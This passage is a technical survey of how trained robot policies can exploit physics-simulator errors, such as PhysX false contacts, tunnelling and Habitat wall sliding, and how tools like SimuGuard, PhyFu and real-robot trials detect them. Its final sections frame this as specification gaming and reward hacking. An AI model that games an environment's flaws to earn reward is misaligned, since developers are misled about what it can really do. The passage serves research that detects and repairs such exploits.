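The spring simulated with explicit Euler ended one second with 2.70 times its initial energy at a step of 10 milliseconds, 1.65 times at 5 milliseconds and 1.28 times at 2.5 milliseconds. Extrapolating linearly from the last two values to a step of zero gives 0.92, close to the true value of 1. Simulations with contacts rarely converge this smoothly, because a slightly earlier collision can change everything after it, but a large change in the result when the step is reduced is still a warning.

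A smaller time step also stops tunnelling. At 5 metres per second, a 10-millimetre ball can pass through a 5-millimetre wall undetected when the step is 4 milliseconds, but with a step of 1 millisecond the engine detects the contact in time to push the ball back. A policy that depends on such a throw should therefore fail in the rerun. The shove through the metal block may still work, because soft contacts let objects sink into each other under steady pressure, however short the step is.

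A stricter solver should stop exploits that depend on incompletely solved contact forces, such as a heavy arm squeezing a light part into its neighbour, but it can make other artifacts worse. With more solver iterations, PhysX threw the can out of its basket about twice as fast.

Developers also have to decide whether to rerun the policy in the changed simulator or replay the recorded actions. If the policy runs again, it can react to the new physics and may do something entirely different. Replaying the recorded actions ensures that any difference comes from the changed setting, but the actions may no longer fit the situation. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* replayed 197 successful episodes that had no flagged artifact in a corrected version of PhysX. The task failed in 27 of these replays because the correction also slightly changed ordinary grasps. A failed replay is therefore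 weak evidence of an exploit unless the replay is identical to the original episode until shortly before the suspicious event.

### Fuzz testing the engine

Developers can also look for errors before training a policy. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random inputs and checks for incorrect behavior. Much of the robotics work surveyed in *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), including the tool RoboFuzz, tests the robot's own software this way. A physics engine is harder to fuzz because it rarely crashes and nobody knows the correct result for a random scene.

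PhyFu, the fuzzer that Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, describe, uses physical laws instead of known answers. If a process has no friction and isn't chaotic, and the outside forces are fixed, two different starting states can't lead to the same final state. PhyFu looks for violations as follows:

1. Start from a state that a person has checked, and simulate it under random forces. Save the states along the way as test cases.
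2. Take one of these states, change it slightly, and simulate both versions.
3. Adjust the changed version until its final state nearly matches the original's. PhyFu does this with gradients, which the tested engines can compute.
4. Record an error if the final states match but the starting states don't, or if the gradients fail to bring the final states together.
5. Choose the next test case far from those that caused no error.

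Xiao and colleagues ran 80,000 tests on four engines, Brax, Warp, Taichi and Nimble, and found 5,932 inputs that triggered errors. They thought 341 of these might be false alarms. Choosing test cases by the rule in the last step raised the number of errors found by at least 13% in every setting. By the time the paper appeared, developers had traced the causes of seven bugs and fixed two.

Some of the bugs could plausibly help a policy. When several objects collided at once in Nimble, the engine applied each impulse twice, which doubled the change in velocity. An agent could have gained extra speed by bringing several objects together. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each step, and a user had separately complained that this led to poor training. Other bugs affected only the simulators' gradients, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't use.

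PhyFu's no-friction rule seriously limits its use in robotics. Two blocks pushed at different speeds can slide to rest in the same place, which the rule would count as an error although the physics is correct. The fuzzer also starts from valid states, because over 70% of randomly generated arm positions were physically impossible. A policy that presses two parts together for several seconds may reach deep overlaps that random forces seldom produce. PhyFu also has no reward, so its results don't show which errors are harmless and which ones training would reinforce.

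In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that bugs arising from complex interactions are hard to find by fuzzing. They tried to detect physics failures from video instead, and collected 1,000 clips from games, half of them with visible errors. The best method judged 69.2% of the clips correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Checking video requires no access to the engine, but video doesn't show forces or overlaps, and an error can last for less than one frame.

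### How SimuGuard finds suspicious motion

SimuGuard, the auditing tool that *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* presents, combines step-level logging with replay. It runs alongside a benchmark's own evaluation program and records the motor commands, the motion of every body and every contact. It then looks for objects that start moving faster than the robot or gravity can explain, in three stages:

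1. Find motion that starts at a contact. The object must have touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, move faster than 0.5 metres per second, and have changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step. Within 240 milliseconds it must also travel at least 4 centimetres and either fly freely for a moment or keep colliding violently with its container.
2. Discard falls. SimuGuard compares the object's peak speed with the speed of free fall, $\sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}$, where $\Delta z$ is the height it has dropped. It keeps the event only if the object is more than 1.5 times as fast. An object that drops 20 centimetres reaches about 2 metres per second, so it would have to exceed 3.
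3. Discard motion passed on by the robot. If the robot shoves a basket across the floor, the bread inside moves at the basket's speed. SimuGuard keeps the event only if the object moves at least 1.5 times as fast as whatever carried it.

In a task where a robot drops bottles into a bin, the gravity stage removed all 20 events that the first stage had flagged. Across 60 episodes from other tasks, SimuGuard agreed with human raters on 58 with the gravity stage and 39 without it.

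Replaying an episode exactly requires more than the robot's recorded actions. PhysX can't restore a saved state exactly once bodies touch, so SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its random seed and replays the motor commands from the first step. It also restores changes that the benchmark's code makes between steps. On LIBERO, all 400 replays matched their recordings exactly, but when SimuGuard left out the solver's recorded starting values, none of 33 replays matched. In one RoboTwin task, the success check depended on the gripper's commanded opening, and 5 of 12 replays gave the wrong outcome until SimuGuard restored that value too.

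In a controlled rerun, SimuGuard replays the episode unchanged until 0.1 seconds before the first artifact and then changes one setting. The timing matters because changing a setting from the first step also turned failures without any artifact into successes. In their preferred rerun, the researchers limit how fast PhysX can push the thrown object out of an overlap, and they remove the limit 0.2 seconds after the artifact. As a check, they applied the same limit to 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcome changed.

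Logging took 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds for each 4-millisecond step in RoboTwin, so the simulation ran slower than real time. This is acceptable for a few thousand test episodes, but a developer training in thousands of parallel simulators would probably have to log only a small sample.

### The false overlap in PhysX

SimuGuard's main finding began with LingBot-VA, a robot model that predicts future video together with its actions. In RoboTwin, the model placed a can in a basket and let go, and the can shot out. In 99 such events, PhysX computed a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres between the can and the thin basket wall. But the overlap didn't exist in the 35 episodes that the researchers traced, where the two pieces involved were a median of 15 millimetres apart when the simulation step began and the can moved less than a millimetre during it.

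The error came from one number in PhysX 5.3.1:

1. For each nearby pair of convex pieces from the can and the basket, PhysX searches for the two closest points with a standard method called GJK, which works with small sets of points such as triangles.
2. A triangle with almost no area gives an unreliable direction, so PhysX rejects a triangle with sides $ab$ and $ac$, measured in metres, if
$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23}.$$
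3. The cross product is twice the triangle's area, so this rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres, whatever its shape. Small pieces of a thin wall produce many good triangles of that size.
4. After the rejection, the search can end early with the wrong points. PhysX then chooses a face that points away from the other object, and counts the gap plus the thickness of the piece as overlap.
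5. The solver removes the supposed overlap within one step. Removing 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds takes about 5.4 metres per second, and the can's velocity typically changed by 4.4.

The triangle test doesn't use mass or friction, so randomizing them would leave the error in every instance. Varying the basket's size would change which triangles are too small, since enlarging the basket by 20% roughly doubles the left side of the inequality. But the threshold would stay the same, and a smaller time step wouldn't correct it either.

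The stress test in which PhysX threw 91% of the cans started from real overlaps of a similar depth, so it shows why the can flies out. The evidence for the false contact comes from other tests.

In their most direct test, the researchers ran PhysX's contact code on the recorded positions outside the simulator. The code returned all 20 false contacts they had traced. With the threshold from PhysX 5.4.0 ($2^{-46}$), it returned none of them and still gave the correct depth for four real contacts.

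The researchers then changed only this threshold in RoboTwin's engine and ran new episodes on five tasks with containers. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 in the original engine, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to zero. Only 83 of the starting scenes were the same in both sets. On those, 8 episodes succeeded only in the repaired engine and 2 only in the original. Results for a second model, HyVLA, are more convincing because there were more episodes. Its successes rose from 269 to 290 of 300, and its episodes with an artifact fell from 40 to one. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's success rate hardly changed.

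The repair doesn't remove every violent separation. In a separate test, a heavy cube landed on a light one and the two actually overlapped by 32 millimetres. PhysX threw the light cube out at 63 metres per second with either threshold. On RoboDojo, which runs PhysX on a graphics processor, the researchers found similar false contacts with thin walls. This threshold doesn't cause those contacts, and the researchers have not yet traced the cause in the code.

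### How far to trust the flags

On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible, and none of 20 difficult comparison clips. The flags were much less reliable elsewhere. When one of the researchers reviewed 400 episodes, only about 26% of the flagged episodes on RoboLab, an NVIDIA benchmark, and 30% on RoboDojo contained a real artifact. Many false alarms on RoboLab came from a rack that slid across the table. SimuGuard missed an artifact in only 1 of the 200 unflagged episodes.

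Simpler rules did worse. The researchers adjusted three of them to flag the same share of RoboLab episodes as SimuGuard, 15.9%:

| Rule | Flags that were real artifacts | Real artifacts that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SimuGuard | 26% | 84% |
| Highest speed | 20% | 65% |
| Largest velocity jump in one step | 19% | 62% |
| Deepest overlap | 13% | 34% |

The low score for overlap depth on RoboLab is relevant to training methods that discard or penalize episodes with deep overlap, though RoboLab's objects are very different from a peg and a socket. On RoboDojo, the depth at the moment of the event was more useful for identifying real artifacts. Of the contacts checked, 8 of the 62 shallower than 3 millimetres were real artifacts, compared with 24 of the 38 deeper ones.

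SimuGuard would miss many of the exploits most likely to help a policy. A peg moving slowly through metal never reaches 0.5 metres per second, and even a faster one would match the speed of the gripper holding it, so the third stage would discard it. The one artifact it missed on RoboLab was a remote control that stuck to an open gripper. The researchers wrote a separate rule for such cases, which flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. In 10 of the 20 they checked, the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it. A policy rewarded for carrying things could benefit more from these errors than from a sudden throw.

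### Detecting a learned exploit

The false overlap shows how an artifact can change a score, but not that a policy learned to use one. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which can't learn, failed in the same way. Of 22 failed demonstrations on the can task, 16 contained an artifact, and 13 of those succeeded when the researchers limited the separation speed.

The artifact mostly hurt LingBot-VA. On the five container tasks, 40 of its 44 failures contained an artifact, and 21 of those 40 became successes in the controlled rerun. But 19 successes also contained an artifact, and 10 of those became failures in the rerun. Some cans had flown up and landed back in the basket. Those 10 successes seem to have depended on the artifact, and in that narrow sense they resemble exploits.

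The numbers also give a rough estimate of the artifact's contribution to the bonus $B$, the average amount by which the simulated return exceeds the real one. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the artifact added 10 successes and removed 21 over 260 episodes:

$$\frac{10 - 21}{260} \approx -0.042.$$

It lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points, so training for success in this simulator would be more likely to discourage it than reinforce it. That could change if some way of dropping the can reliably landed it back in the basket.

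To find a learned exploit, a developer would have to follow the policy through training. Suppose a share $f$ of its episodes contain the artifact, and those episodes lose an average return of $g$ when the developer reruns them without it. The artifact then contributes $f g$ to the average return. With the invented returns for the peg task, the return is 0.9 higher when a shove succeeds than when it fails. If the policy shoves in 1 episode in 1,000 early in training and in 60% of episodes later, the contribution rises from 0.0009 to 0.54. A rise like this would be strong evidence of a learned exploit, because a clumsy policy that sometimes triggers an artifact should not show one.

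The developer could also restart episodes just before the artifact and compare how often different versions of the policy trigger it. If the policy has learned to exploit the artifact, later versions should trigger it more often than earlier ones from the same state. SimuGuard used similar restarts with LingBot-VA, restarting 21 failed can episodes one second before the artifact. With the physics unchanged, the model succeeded in 10 of them because it sampled different actions.

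Unfamiliar states can also be a sign that a policy is exploiting simulator errors. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, the failed walking policies had strayed about seven times as far from the recorded data as the original policy. A policy trained in the released network, which mostly walked successfully, had strayed only 1.9 times as far. A new but legitimate technique could also take a robot far from earlier recordings, so distance alone doesn't establish exploitation.

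The strongest test is to repair the artifact and continue training. The exploits found by Sims's creatures and the robots in NERO disappeared once the developers fixed the bugs. If the behaviour then disappears, the policy was probably using the artifact, but if the behaviour continues and earns the same return, the artifact was probably incidental.

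## Comparing simulated results with real robots

A developer has to suspect a simulator artifact before repairing it or rerunning an episode without it. A trial on a real robot doesn't require that suspicion, because the policy can't benefit from physically impossible events there. But real trials are slow, and an exploit can damage the robot, so it matters how much a developer can learn from a few trials.

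### Navigation agents that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2020) examined whether an indoor navigation policy that beats another in simulation also beats it on a robot. The study also found that agents had learned to slide along walls.

The experiment used Habitat, the simulator from a 2019 navigation competition. An agent starts in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a point whose distance and direction it is given. In this experiment, the agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

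When a simulated agent ran into a wall, Habitat let it slide along the wall, but the real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact. Many simulators and game engines deliberately include sliding because it makes movement smoother for a human player. Like the movement rule that made box surfing possible, this convenience became a problem when agents trained with it.

The competition scored agents by success weighted by path length, or SPL:

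$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\, \frac{l_i}{\max(p_i, l_i)}.$$

For episode $i$ of $N$, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $l_i$ is the length of the shortest possible path, and $p_i$ is the length of the agent's path. Habitat computed $p_i$ by adding up the straight-line distances between the agent's positions $x_t$ before and after each action:

$$p_i = \sum_t \lVert x_{t+1} - x_t \rVert.$$

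Habitat records the length of each step as the straight-line distance between its start and end points, which is correct for an ordinary step but too short for a slide around a corner. Suppose that in one step an agent slides 15 centimetres along one side of a box and then 10 centimetres around a right-angled corner. It has moved 25 centimetres, but Habitat records about 18, the length of a straight line through the box. As a result, some agents' recorded paths were shorter than the shortest possible path. The scoring formula caps each episode's score at 1, but shortened steps can still make up for a detour elsewhere.

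Sliding probably also helped in a simpler way, because a badly aimed step still moved the agent along instead of leaving it stuck.

Each agent trained for 500 million steps in 72 scanned buildings. The rooms and furniture differed between buildings, but agents that trained with sliding could slide in all of them, so training across many buildings couldn't remove the advantage of sliding.

### Nine models in a copied room

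For a direct comparison, the experimenters arranged tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre lab, in three layouts of increasing difficulty, and scanned each layout with a 3D camera to copy it into the simulator. They tested nine models, none of which had trained in this room. Each model drove five routes per layout, three times each, both in the simulator and on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, for a total of 405 simulated runs and 405 real ones. The real runs took 40.5 hours under human supervision, while a full set of simulated runs took less than a minute.

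To measure how well the simulator predicted reality, Kadian and colleagues defined the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient. If model $i$ scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, and $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{r}$ are the averages over all models, it is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(r_i - \bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})^2}}.$$

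A correlation coefficient of 1 means that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and a value near 0 means that simulated scores barely help predict real ones. Adding the same amount to every simulated score doesn't change the coefficient, so the coefficient can't reveal an exploit that benefits all the models equally.

The experimenters then searched for the simulator settings with the highest coefficient. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of actuation noise, which is random error in how far the agent moves or turns. The best combination was no sliding and no noise:

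| Settings for the simulated test | SRCC for success | SRCC for SPL | Pairs of models in the wrong order by SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding, no noise (as in the 2019 competition) | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| No sliding, no noise | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

Neither row has any noise, and both use the same models, so the whole improvement came from switching off sliding during the test. With sliding on, nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, although their real success rates varied widely. The simulated success rates were therefore too similar to rank the models, which largely explains the coefficient of 0.18.

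### How much nine models can show

Nine models are very few for estimating a correlation. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.55 to 0.75 for the coefficient of 0.18, and 0.41 to 0.97 for the coefficient of 0.844. The intervals overlap, but this isn't a proper test of the difference, because both coefficients use the same real runs.

One model, which estimated depth from colour images, also accounts for much of the improvement in the SPL coefficient. It scored 0.37 in the simulated copy of the room, with or without sliding, but 0.53 in the real room. Without this model, the coefficient would have risen only from 0.79 to 0.91.

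Kadian and colleagues also chose the best of 22 settings and reported its coefficient on the same nine pairs of scores, which tends to overstate how well that setting predicts. Testing it with new models or in a different room would have been fairer. This is less of a concern for sliding, because the real robot does stop on contact. It is more of a concern for noise, because zero noise gave the best predictions even though no real robot moves exactly as commanded. They suggest that their noise model may not have matched real conditions. As with the friction values fitted to tossed cubes, the setting that predicts best isn't necessarily the physically correct one.

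The experiment shows even less about what training with sliding does to a policy. The three models that trained with sliding had no noise in training, and the six that trained without sliding all had noise. Their SPL on the real robot was:

| Input | Trained with sliding, no noise | Trained without sliding, half noise | Trained without sliding, full noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
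| Depth estimated from colour images | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Colour images | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The models trained with sliding did reasonably well in this room, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". Among the models that used colour images, the one trained with sliding clearly beat the two trained without it. Noise may have made training harder for those two, or the difference may be due to chance, since each result comes from a single trained model.

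When the experimenters switched sliding off in the simulated copy of the room, the three models that had trained with it lost 0.20 of SPL on average. The six that had never trained with sliding could not have learned to exploit it, but they still lost 0.13 because sliding had made the test easier. In a larger set of scanned buildings, the losses were 0.27 and 0.17. Perhaps a third of the drop in the models trained with sliding therefore reflects something they learned from it, though the difference in noise makes even that share uncertain.

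The paper attributes the gap between simulation and reality largely to agents learning to exploit the simulator. It makes a good case that sliding inflated the simulated scores, but much of that inflation didn't require a learned exploit. Separating the effect of learned exploits from the rest of the inflation would require training each kind of model with and without sliding at the same noise level, preferably several times.

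### What changed afterwards

The competition's organizers acted on the finding. According to AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020), they switched off sliding, added noise to the agents' movements and camera images, and stopped giving agents their exact position in the main navigation task. The movement noise was based on the same LoCoBot measurements as the model that Kadian and colleagues had doubted.

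The new task was much harder, and the winning team's agent succeeded in only 28% of episodes. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques* reports that a policy with near-perfect results in the earlier, noiseless task succeeded in 0.3% of episodes under the new conditions. The organizers changed several things at once, so this drop can't be attributed to sliding alone. No longer knowing its exact position probably hurt the policy most. For the 2021 competition, AI Habitat (2021) changed only the camera's tilt in the task specifications.

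Sliding is still available in AI Habitat. The simulator's *SimulatorConfiguration* documentation page lists a setting called "allow_sliding", so anyone comparing two Habitat results needs to know which value each experiment used.

*EmbodiedSplat* (2025) applies the coefficient to scenes that developers scan themselves. Chhablani, Ye and colleagues filmed rooms at a university with an iPhone, turned the recordings into 3D models, and continued training navigation policies in those models. In the real rooms, the success rate was 20 percentage points higher than for policies trained only on existing collections of scanned buildings, and 40 points higher than for policies trained only on synthetic ones. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.87 to 0.97.

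This supports using such scans to choose between policies, but not to predict how often a policy will succeed. The simulated agents had up to 1,000 steps to reach the goal and the real robot had 100, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

### Using real trials to steer the search

Kadian and colleagues tested their policies on the robot after training. The transferability approach, which Koos and others developed about a decade earlier, uses trials on a real robot during the search. If a few trials can show which behaviours the simulator gets wrong, the search can avoid those behaviours.

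*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) explains the method with a small four-legged robot that had to walk as far as possible in ten seconds. Two numbers determined its gait, the angle around which the joints swung and the size of the swing. Because there were only two, the researchers could map almost every possible gait with 5,500 trials in the Bullet engine and 5,500 on the real robot.

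The simulated map had four main peaks, where the robot walked far, but the real map seemed to have only one. In one corner of the map, the gaits were excellent in simulation and very poor in reality. When the researchers evolved gaits only in simulation, the best ones covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 on the robot. But many other gaits covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and on the robot. The simulator was accurate enough for those gaits, so the researchers only had to keep the search among them.

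The method works roughly like this:

1. Run a few gaits in the simulator and on the robot, and measure how far the two paths of the robot's centre differ.
2. Fit a model that predicts this difference for other gaits. Its inputs come from the simulator and are the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading.
3. Evolve gaits for two objectives at once, a long simulated distance and a small predicted difference.
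4. Every 20 generations, choose the gait that differs most from the others, test it on the robot, and update the model.
5. At the end, choose the gait with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted difference is acceptably small.

The predictive model can be very simple. Mouret and colleagues used inverse distance weighting, which averages the differences $D_i$ measured so far and gives more weight to gaits with similar behaviour. In its standard form, if $b$ describes the new gait's simulated behaviour, $b_i$ describes the behaviour of tested gait $i$, and $k$ sets how quickly the weight falls, the prediction is

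$$\hat{D}(b) = \frac{\sum_i w_i D_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\lVert b - b_i \rVert^k}.$$

With about ten real trials, the method found gaits that covered similar distances in simulation and on the robot. They also went further on the robot than gaits from any of the alternatives, which included 20 trials of evolution directly on the robot and a simulated search followed by ten steps of fine-tuning. But the method lost some performance, since it found neither the best possible gait in simulation nor the best possible gait on the robot, each of which covered about 1,500 millimetres.

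Learning to predict the difference between simulation and reality could work well against some exploits. Mouret and colleagues mention that in many simulators, robots jump unrealistically high when they hit the ground, apparently because of depenetration, in which the simulator pushes overlapping bodies apart. After a few failed trials on the real robot, a model could predict a large difference for any gait that raises the robot's centre above a certain height. This is much easier to learn than correct contact physics.

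However, the model can only avoid an artifact that its inputs reveal. In the peg task, careful insertion and the shove through metal both leave the peg at the same depth, so a model that received only the final depth couldn't distinguish them. It would need another input, such as the deepest overlap. The method also avoids behaviours that would do better in reality than in simulation, because it penalizes any difference between the two.

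The evidence from the walking robot is also limited. The gait had only two parameters, and many good gaits existed. Mouret and colleagues attribute most of the gap between simulated and real results to slipping feet and unstable gaits, so some of the failures may have been ordinary poor transfer rather than exploits.

The approach has since worked on a harder problem. In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, Cully and Mouret (2014) used it to find a collection of gaits that let a six-legged robot reach every point within its range, with a few dozen short experiments on the robot. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) describes a related procedure for robots made of living tissue. The designers first discarded simulated designs that failed when they added noise to the controls. They then built some of the remaining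 designs and used the real results to restrict the next round of simulation.

### How few trials are enough

A few real trials can expose a policy that uses an exploit in every episode. Suppose a policy almost always succeeds in simulation, and its developer would accept an 80% success rate in reality. If it fails its first three real trials, the developer can be fairly sure that something is wrong, because a policy with an 80% success rate would fail all three less than 1% of the time.

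An exploit that the policy seldom uses is much harder to find. If it appears in a random 5% of episodes, ten trials have only a 40% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires 59 trials. Ten successes in ten trials are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%.

Developers can do better by choosing trials than by drawing them at random. They could recreate the starting conditions of simulated episodes with a logged deep overlap or unexplained energy. To look for wall sliding, they could start the robot next to the corner of a box, with the goal on the other side.

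A failure on the real robot doesn't show whether the policy exploited a simulator error or simply transferred poorly, so it helps to record the real trial and compare it with the matching simulated episode. If the two agree until the robot touches something and then diverge immediately, the simulator's contact model is a likely cause. If they drift apart from the start, a wrong delay or motor strength in the simulator is more plausible. Divergence at contact isn't enough to identify an exploit, since a wrong friction value can also cause it.

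Success on the robot doesn't rule out an artifact either, as with the fixed-wing aircraft. The navigation models trained with sliding also often reached their goals.

### Protecting the robot

Exploits can be more dangerous to test on a real robot than ordinary mistakes because many require force or speed. A simulated peg that passes through metal meets little resistance, but a real arm making the same movement presses against a solid block with its full strength.

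Kadian and colleagues used a fairly safe setup, with a small robot, cardboard obstacles and bump sensors. They still ended an episode after 40 collisions to prevent damage, and a person had to supervise the runs. An agent that reached this limit was usually stuck and likely to fail anyway, so the limit probably had little effect on the results.

A developer could limit a robot arm's contact force. If the shove needs 50 newtons and the limit is 10, the arm stops before it does much harm, and the recording shows that the policy was pressing on the wall instead of lining up the peg. A low limit can also stop legitimate work, such as fastening the snap-fit buckle that needed 15 newtons, so a stop at the limit isn't proof of an exploit.

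A developer could also end the test early if the first two trials both fail. This rule would stop a policy with a real success rate of 90% only 1% of the time, and a policy that always relies on an exploit would put the robot at risk only twice.

The transferability approach carries a risk because it deliberately tests unusual candidates on the robot before anyone knows how they will behave there. That was reasonable for a small walking robot that could go through thousands of trials, but a large humanoid might break in a single fall. Developers can reduce the risk by checking each candidate's simulated episode for large forces and deep overlaps before running it on the robot.

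## Whether exploiting a simulator is specification gaming

A developer who has confirmed an exploit can change the reward, the simulator or both. The choice depends partly on what kind of fault an exploit is, and researchers disagree about that. Under a broad definition of specification gaming, every exploit qualifies because the developer described the task badly, but under a narrower one, the description may have been right and only the simulated physics wrong.

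### The simulator as part of the task

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term broadly, counting the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. In effect, the developer of the peg task has specified that, under the simulator's laws of motion, the peg should end up deep. Shoving it through solid metal meets that specification but isn't what the developer wanted, so it fits the definition. Krakovna and colleagues also list exploiting simulator bugs as a class of specification gaming, and give the example of a simulated robot that should have learned to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

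"Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity" (Krakovna et al., 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. It identifies the underlying problem as a "failure of abstraction" rather than the simulator bug itself. The designer had assumed something false about the simulator's physics, probably without thinking about it, and the robot's behaviour depended on that mistake.

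In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine an agent that discovers a buffer overflow, a programming error that lets data overwrite neighbouring memory, and uses it to get a very high reward. They write that to the agent this is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works". They also expect more complicated systems to offer more ways to do this, which seems right for a physics engine with thousands of possible contacts. But their overflow is in the code that computes the reward, so the example doesn't settle whether exploiting a fault in the simulator's contact code is specification gaming.

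### The right reward under the wrong physics

The same paper also supports the narrower view. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong, and put reward hacking under wrong objectives. A separate category covers systems that had a correct objective but learned from poor or insufficient data. It includes distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those it trained in, such as a cleaning robot that learned its strategies in an office and then works in a factory. A policy that learned to insert pegs in a simulation where objects can pass through metal could easily go in this category.

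*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes specification problems from robustness problems. Each of its small test environments has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. A failure is a robustness problem if the reward matches this function and a specification problem if it doesn't. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits these environments, lists coping with changed dynamics under robustness.

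The current peg reward would fail this test because it measures only how far the tip is below the block's surface. A policy could reach the same depth by lowering the peg beside the block, which would also work on a real workbench. That is specification gaming on either view. If the developer also required the tip to be inside the block's outline, lowering the peg beside the block would earn nothing, but the shove would still earn the full return. The reward would then be correct for a real block, because the tip can get inside only through the hole.

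Even so, the test's result depends on whether it is applied in the simulator or to real blocks. A person watching the simulated shove would call it a failure, but the reward code would count it as a success, so the reward and the intended result differ within the simulator. They match only when both are applied to real blocks.

### From two rewards to two sets of physics

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. They fix an environment, including its transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

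$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. Each room is worth 1 to the owner, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns nothing and is worth 2. The reward therefore prefers the worse policy.

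Both returns in this definition come from the same behaviour in the same world. If $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^\pi(s,a)\, R_i(s,a).$$

To cover a faulty simulator, the definition has to keep one reward $R$ and vary the transition function instead:

$$J_T(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F_T^\pi(s,a)\, R_T(s,a), \qquad R_T(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, R(s,a,s').$$

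The transition function now affects which states the policy reaches. When the reward depends on the next state, the transition function also affects the average reward for an action. Pressing a crooked peg against the wall earns a high reward in the simulator because the next state has the peg deeper in the block. The reward formula is the same on a real block, but the action earns less because the peg doesn't move.

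With $J_{\text{sim}}$ for the simulated return and $J_{\text{real}}$ for the real one, the condition becomes

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) < J_{\text{sim}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi').$$

The peg task meets this condition if every instance contains the artifact. Careful insertion earns 0.8 in both the simulator and reality, while the shove earns 1.0 in the simulator and 0.1 in reality.

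However, this condition is too broad to define an exploit. A gentle push learned under too little friction could also meet it, although that push is physically possible. A definition would also need to require that the policy's advantage disappears when the impossible transitions are removed. Rerunning an episode without the artifact is a practical way to test this.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that if the policy set contains every possible policy, including random ones, two reward functions are always hackable unless one is constant or both rank all policies identically. The proof depends on both returns being linear in the same visit counts. The same policy produces different counts under two transition functions, so the result doesn't automatically carry over to simulators. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable pair doesn't guarantee hacking. Likewise, a simulator can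 contain an error that would yield high reward but that training never finds.

Their definition counts even a tiny disagreement in ranking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a threshold by comparing the trained policy with an existing one. In its traffic example, a policy counts as reward hacking because it earns less true reward than typical human driving. Developers could apply the same test to simulators. The shove would count if an ordinary hand-written insertion routine earned more than 0.1 on the real block. A navigation policy that had learned to slide along walls might not count if it still beat the robot's existing controller.

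### Which repair works

Rewording the goal doesn't stop a false contact from paying. The reward has to penalize the contact itself, or some sign of it, as the penalties for penetration do. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, developed a general form of this idea for two environments that have the same reward and different dynamics. They add a correction to the reward for each step:

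$$\Delta r = \log p_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a) - \log p_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a).$$

If a movement is equally likely in both environments, the correction is zero. Suppose a single step of shoving takes the peg through the wall with probability 0.9 in the simulator and 0.001 in reality. The correction is then about −6.8. In the earlier example, this would reduce the reward for a successful shove from 10 to about 3.2. The best ordinary push earns 4, so training would favour it.

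Developers rarely know these probabilities, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the correction with two classifiers trained to tell simulated transitions from real ones. The classifiers need some real data, so the algorithm occasionally runs the current policy in the real environment. For the peg task, that could mean trying the shove on a real block.

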